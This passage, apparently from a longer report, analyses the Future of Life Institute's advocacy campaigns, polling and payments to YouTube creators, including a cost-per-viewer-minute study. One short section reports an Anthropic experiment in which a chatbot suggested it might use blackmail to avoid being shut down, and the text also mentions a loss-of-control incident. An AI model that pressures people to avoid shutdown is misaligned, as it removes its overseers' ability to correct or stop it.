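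The main weakness of a cap on computation is that AI systems become more efficient. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for the largest models, a cap set in March 2025 would now allow a system that would have needed about five times as much computation then. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would affect more and more ordinary hardware. The boundary around Tool AI is also hard to maintain. Aguirre accepts that improving one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that a capable general system may be easy to make autonomous.

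The essay's website, *Keep the Future Human*, carries endorsements from Russell, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the former congressman Brad Carson. FLI later promoted the essay through its creative contest. No government has adopted the caps. Aguirre wrote that the missing ingredient was political and social will, which would probably come either from "intense effort by education and advocacy groups" or from a serious AI disaster. He hoped for the former. His argument is about as clear a reason as FLI has given for spending so much on communications.

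### The Statement on Superintelligence

The next open letter was a single sentence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and kept under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October.

The second condition, public buy-in, was new. In 2023 FLI had wanted laboratories and experts to work out when it was safe to continue. The new condition would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. FLI did not specify how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in, which made the sentence easier to sign but much less useful as a draft law than Aguirre's proposals.

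Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did many people with no background in AI, including Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the businessman Richard Branson. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. There are now 134,015, over four times as many as on the pause letter.

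FLI released a poll alongside the statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, of 2,000 US adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised this as 64% agreement with the statement against 5% for the status quo.

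The two positions differ slightly. The 64% seems to combine people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it once it is safe. FLI's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) groups answers about expert-level AI the same way. People in the second group may want strict safety tests rather than a legal ban. Nearly a third of respondents chose neither the 64% position nor the 5% one. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no regulation. Public support for caution is therefore well established, but support for a prohibition depends more on which other options the question offers.

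No government has prohibited superintelligence. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build it. FLI welcomed the call but asked for practical measures.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI and its allies drafted a much broader document at a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and announced it on 4 March. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contrasts a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions and then in most jobs, with a path on which AI serves them. Its five principles are:

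- keeping humans in charge
- avoiding concentration of power
- protecting the human experience, including childhood, family and community
- human agency and liberty
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies

The first principle still includes a ban on superintelligence, but the signatories also want safety tests for consumer AI products before release and criminal liability for executives responsible for the worst harms. A parent worried about a chatbot can support these demands without having an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction.

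The preamble also attacks "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Three years earlier, Gebru and her colleagues had linked FLI itself to hopes for a posthuman future.

The individual endorsers include Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader on the left. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than forty organisations on its website, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI, a protest group named after the earlier demand for a pause.

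By September more than a million people had signed. The campaign group Ekō collected signatures through a petition, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*. Ekō said FLI's coalition had asked it to make the petition part of the largest public campaign on AI in history. Ekō warns of job losses, surveillance, addicted children and higher energy bills, and accuses "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of treating the world as a laboratory. Musk had signed the pause letter and paid for FLI's first grants. A million signatures show broad sympathy, but they are weaker evidence of how many people would vote or campaign on the issue, because signing takes only a name, a country and an email address.

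FLI commissioned another poll for the launch. In *New Poll* (2026), it reported that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters backed human oversight of AI, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies held accountable. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. This format gives a clear result, but few people will choose recklessness over oversight, and the answers show little about what respondents would give up for oversight.

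### Advertising, the assembly and grants

At about the same time, FLI began a national US advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Its newsletter announced the campaign on 1 March 2026, according to a copy of FLI's homepage on the Longterm Wiki. The aim is to build a movement for "commonsense regulation to keep AI safe and under our control". FLI's communications page lists neither the campaign's budget nor where the advertisements ran. The 2026 accounts should give a better idea of how much the campaign added to FLI's marketing costs.

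Later in the year, FLI brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for the one-day Pro-Human Assembly. It devoted a whole issue of its newsletter to the event, which it called a "historic gathering". An assembly can help organisations work together after signatures have been collected, though attendance alone doesn't show that they will.

FLI also pays organisations to reach particular groups. Its Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI programme gives grants to "educate and engage stakeholder groups", as well as the general public. The reasoning resembles that of the accelerator. A union or a church already has its members' trust, just as a creator already has an audience, and FLI would find it slow and expensive to build either itself. FLI's short description of the programme names no recipients, so readers can't tell from it whether FLI funds any of the groups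 that endorsed the declaration.

Some of this work takes place through other bodies. Aguirre is one of the five co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, and FLI is on its steering committee. One of the coalition's projects is to develop campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

### From "pause" to "pro-human"

FLI's vocabulary changed gradually. "Pause" described an action that only a few laboratories could take, and raised technical questions about what they should stop. The title of Aguirre's essay introduced "human" as the thing to protect. In its press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, FLI imagined a "pro-human AI renaissance" built on AI tools. By 2026 the movement was called "pro-human", and it described what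 the companies were doing as a "race to replace".

These phrases appeal to the public because few people want to be anti-human and replacement is easier to picture than a training run. They also hide disagreements. A teachers' union may oppose replacing teachers with systems that Aguirre would call tools, while a Christian family group may care most about AI companions. Such a coalition can agree that companies need stricter rules but disagree about which rules should come first. FLI is also demanding more, though in softer language, than when it called for a six-month pause.

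FLI now uses the same language throughout the rest of its work, including the accelerator's priority topics. Its homepage has the slogan "Fighting for a human future", although the description it supplies to search engines still says it is best known for the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers.

FLI has also begun to judge its progress by elections. On 5 November 2026 its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, responded to the Senate midterm results with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The results are weak evidence that the campaigns worked, because voters had many other reasons for their choices. Buterin, whose gift paid for most of FLI's growth, has objected to its turn towards political campaigning.

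## Why FLI pays creators, and whether it works

FLI does not fully explain on the accelerator's page how it expects payments to YouTubers to make AI safer. Its theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its spending to produce the result it wants, is partly a matter of inference. The Future of Life Institute seems to be counting on four steps:

1. A creator whom viewers already trust reaches people whom FLI can't. FLI says it wants to "spread the word to new audiences". It does not mention trust, but its preference for creators with a following implies it.
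2. Viewers come to understand the risk. FLI states this directly, and wants explanations that audiences "can understand and relate to".
3. Their concern becomes political demand. This is an inference, since FLI says only that it hopes to "spark broader conversations".
4. Governments respond by restraining the race to AGI. This is also an inference. FLI calls for "decisive action" without saying who should take it.

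In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre looked to advocacy to turn concern about AGI into the political will for legal limits on it. The accelerator's priorities since September 2026 fit that approach, because they use the terms "race-to-replace" and "pro-human path" from FLI's petitions and declaration. Someone who watches a funded video and later comes across a petition may well find the same argument in both.

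### Reach

Established creators can reach far more people than most advocacy groups by themselves. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

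The article does not give the price of either collaboration, and 8,000 views in more than a year is easy to beat. FLI's own channel has about 17 million views, most of them for its films, so it needs other people's audiences less than ControlAI does. Few organisations, though, can count on making another film as popular as *Slaughterbots*.

Those audiences may not be new, since subscribers to a channel about AI risk probably worry about it already. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and took part in the Frame Fellowship, is a better example of what FLI says it wants. She told the Post that about 70% of her audience are women, that many of her viewers are in East Africa and the African diaspora, and that they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. She mostly talks about AI and jobs.

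### Viewer minutes per dollar

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to measure what such videos achieve for their cost. Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants for the fundraising site Manifund and Austin Chen works there, so they had some stake in the answer. When Chen introduced the study to Manifund's newsletter readers, he wrote that videos were among the site's most popular projects and that it might fund more of them.

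Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give viewer minutes, the total time people spent watching. When creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three terms are judgements:

- Qa is the value of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more.
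- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. If two minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.5.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the person doing the sum wants viewers to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

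Abramovitch divided each channel's quality-adjusted viewer minutes by the cost of making its videos. He counted creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar.

He then compared this with buying attention directly. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting a video on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, which is about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person. The figure of 24 is the fairest comparison because it is the only one adjusted for quality. Good channels did six to twelve times better than that, and the real gap is larger because the advertising figures exclude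 the cost of making the advertisement.

At 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, the accelerator's planned $1.2 million a year would buy 360 million minutes, or roughly one for each person in the United States. FLI has not published the viewing figures needed to compare the accelerator's actual results with this estimate.

*Writing Doom*, the short film that won FLI's 2024 contest, allows a rough check. William Kiely, a commenter on the study, multiplied its 507,000 views by 27 minutes and by one third to get about 4.56 million viewer minutes. Dividing by the $20,000 prize gives 228 per dollar. This figure is not adjusted for quality, so it cannot be compared directly with the 150 to 300. The prize is also not the production cost, and Kiely did not know whether it had covered Suzy Shepherd's expenses and time. For FLI, the relevant cost is arguably the full $70,000 in prizes, since it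 could not have known in advance which entry would do well. That lowers the figure to 65 per dollar, not counting views of the other winners.

### Errors and weights

Several creators disputed the numbers. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the podcast The Inside View and posts clips about AI on TikTok, said the study had understated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389 per dollar. Abramovitch accepted corrections to viewing data in general but stood by his estimate of Trazzi's costs. Trazzi had counted only the four weeks covered by his grant, while Abramovitch had counted about thirteen weeks of work, paid or not, and said he had treated everyone the same way.

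Trazzi also noticed that the study had credited FLI's podcast with the views of FLI's whole channel. Abramovitch confirmed this and said FLI had not yet replied to his request for data. Trazzi thought 33% was too high for podcasts, because viewers of his own most popular episodes watched 12% on average.

Miles found errors in the other direction. By his account, the study had assumed more than three times the funding he had received and left out his videos for another YouTube channel, Computerphile, which account for most of the time people spend watching him. Together, these errors made his work look at least twelve times less cost-effective than it was. Chen replied that the cost probably included income Miles had given up, which is a reasonable answer about the cost but doesn't address the missing videos.

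Chen had said that he and Abramovitch were more confident in the relative rankings than in what a quality-adjusted minute is worth. Errors this large make the rankings hard to trust too. The finding that a good channel beats advertising is safer, because Miles and Trazzi both thought the study had undervalued them. But it applies only to channels that succeeded. Jamie Harris, another commenter, pointed out that an estimate for YouTube funding as a whole would have to include projects that collapsed or never found an audience. The accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and some have probably failed.

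The quality weights caused a further dispute. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall weight of 0.2, one sixtieth of Miles's, although Trazzi's second most watched video is an interview with Miles. Abramovitch replied that he had asked around 50 people about AI safety creators and that everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch encouraged readers to put in their own weights.

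That is good evidence that Miles recruits researchers, but FLI mainly wants to change public opinion and policy. It may value reaching a million ordinary voters more than reaching a thousand computer science students, so a spreadsheet that used FLI's weights could rank the same channels quite differently.

### Watching and acting

Counting viewer minutes also gives the hundredth minute the same weight as the first. Michael Dickens, who thought the first minute mattered far more, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 views per dollar, while AI in Context, a channel with expensive, film-like videos, had 36. Abramovitch replied that people seldom act on a video of a minute or less, and that he thought value rose only slightly more slowly than viewing time. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, supported him by noting that a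 view of a short clip earns a creator 10 to 100 times less from advertising than a view of a long video, which suggests short clips have little influence on what people do.

One commenter said that counting viewer minutes was like counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases the nets prevent. Abramovitch agreed that his real goal was to get people to think, change careers, protest and write to governments, and called viewer minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement.

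The best example of the difference is a video by Siliconversations, an animation channel that has reportedly received FLI money, though this video promoted a ControlAI tool for writing to elected representatives. Trazzi reported that it led to 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got far more views but produced fewer emails. Trazzi thought this was because Siliconversations had devoted the whole video to sending the email, whereas most creators talk about AI risk in general and leave a link below the video.

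If FLI wants political pressure, this is a strong argument for funding videos that make one specific request. But legislators may discount emails sent through a campaign tool, and a channel that keeps asking its viewers to lobby may lose the ones who came for something else.

### Persuasion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

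This is evidence against a common criticism of the pause letter, that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich, where he works, that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". But the experiments measured individual concern, so they could not show whether journalists, funders and legislators, who have limited time and money, neglect one risk when they take up another.

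Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more sceptical about extinction as a campaign message. They argue that it has failed to produce sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Based on a message test with 1,063 people, they argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who campaign on AI safety, so they have practical experience but also a professional interest in how campaigns frame the issue.

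The two papers are compatible, since a warning about extinction can make people somewhat more worried about it and still leave it near the bottom of their list of concerns. FLI's priorities for the accelerator include replacement and current harms as well as loss of control. Leading with jobs may not build support for FLI's main demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, because someone who fears unemployment might be content with retraining or a tax on automation.

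Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in the press, provide some evidence on longer formats. Its founder, Otto, reported in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's study that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing the group's material, and that the change persisted. That is a large effect, but it may not carry over to YouTube, where viewers haven't agreed to pay attention as survey participants have and can leave after ten seconds. FLI could test its funded videos more directly by showing one to a random half of a survey panel and questioning everyone again a few months later.

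### Why polls cannot settle it

By 2026, polls showed that Americans were wary of advanced AI, but polls can't separate any effect of FLI's videos from the effects of everything else that was happening.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and Florida's criminal investigation of an AI company. People also saw AI at work and worried about their jobs. Any of these could have raised concern about AI among people who had never watched a funded video. Concern probably also led people to seek out such videos, so even if viewers were more worried than non-viewers, that would not show that the videos caused the worry.

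### Who pays for public concern

Some opponents of AI regulation believe that safety groups have been too effective. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle that includes Tallinn and Buterin. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

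The money is certainly concentrated, at FLI as elsewhere, but most of the spending in Weiss-Blatt's total can't have raised public fear through YouTube, because the Post reports that for a decade donors mainly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions. China and the United States also differ in many ways besides how much philanthropists spend on AI safety. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. This was a good reply in November 2025, but it is a weaker defence of FLI now that its 2026 campaigns have taken up jobs and children, though campaigning on a fear people already have is different from creating it.

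Buterin's objection is harder for FLI to dismiss, because his gift paid for most of its growth. In March 2026 he warned about large-scale political action with big money. The main counterargument, from Aguirre's essay, is that governments will not act without organised public pressure. The AI industry also has large sums in politics, including well-funded groups described by the Post that are backed by Meta and OpenAI and want to limit regulation. FLI would give up a great deal if it stopped campaigning while they continued. But Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Post that money on both sides has polarised the field and made it harder to deal with AI's effects on civil rights. The accelerator adds somewhat to that problem by preferring FLI's campaign themes, more than it would if it funded only neutral explainers.

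### Titles and stories

YouTube rewards alarming titles, whoever pays for the video. Spartz told creators in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. Nothing suggests that FLI paid for the video.

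The new title had a basis in the research, but many people who saw it would have come away with a different idea of what the experiment was mainly about. The video would score much higher under the viewer-minute formula with the new title, because views go up at once and the only correction is for someone to lower Qf by hand. FLI warned in its worldbuilding contest that vivid depictions of danger can make people ignore how likely it is. A funder that cares about this could ask for accurate titles in its grant agreements, which would restrict creators only modestly and be easy to check.

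### Disclosure and independence

FLI requires creators to disclose its support, which lets viewers discount what they hear. Disclosure does not make creators independent, because a YouTuber who hopes for a second grant still has a reason to avoid criticising FLI, even if nobody there asks to see a script. Disclosure may also weaken the trust from viewers that makes creators worth paying.

Hank Green shows that sponsored creators can keep their own opinions. After making the SciShow episode with ControlAI, he told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel. But Green is one of the best-known science communicators on YouTube and can afford to lose a sponsor. A new channel that depends on a single grant is in a much weaker position. FLI could reduce the pressure on such channels by publicly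 promising not to review scripts and publishing a list of its grantees, so that people could compare what grantees say before and after they are funded.

### Other programmes for creators

The Frame Fellowship, which Chen co-founded, trains creators as well as paying them. Its first group of eleven spent eight weeks in the San Francisco area in early 2026 with mentors, studio space and access to researchers. Many were new to the subject, so training may prevent mistakes that a grant alone would not. The training also immerses creators in one community's view of AI, which is a subtler influence than a quota on topics. The organisers say 60% of the fellows went on to get funding, contracts or partnerships with FLI, ControlAI and others, so Frame is partly a source of candidates for programmes like the accelerator.

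The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, is also trying to mobilise creators. In June 2026 it hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, to lead its work with the public (Center for AI Safety, 2026). In October it announced three initiatives aimed at creators and the music industry, among others. With several funders now looking for capable creators, those creators have more choice of whom to work with and less reason to please any one funder. It is also harder for FLI to know whether someone else would have paid for a video it funded.
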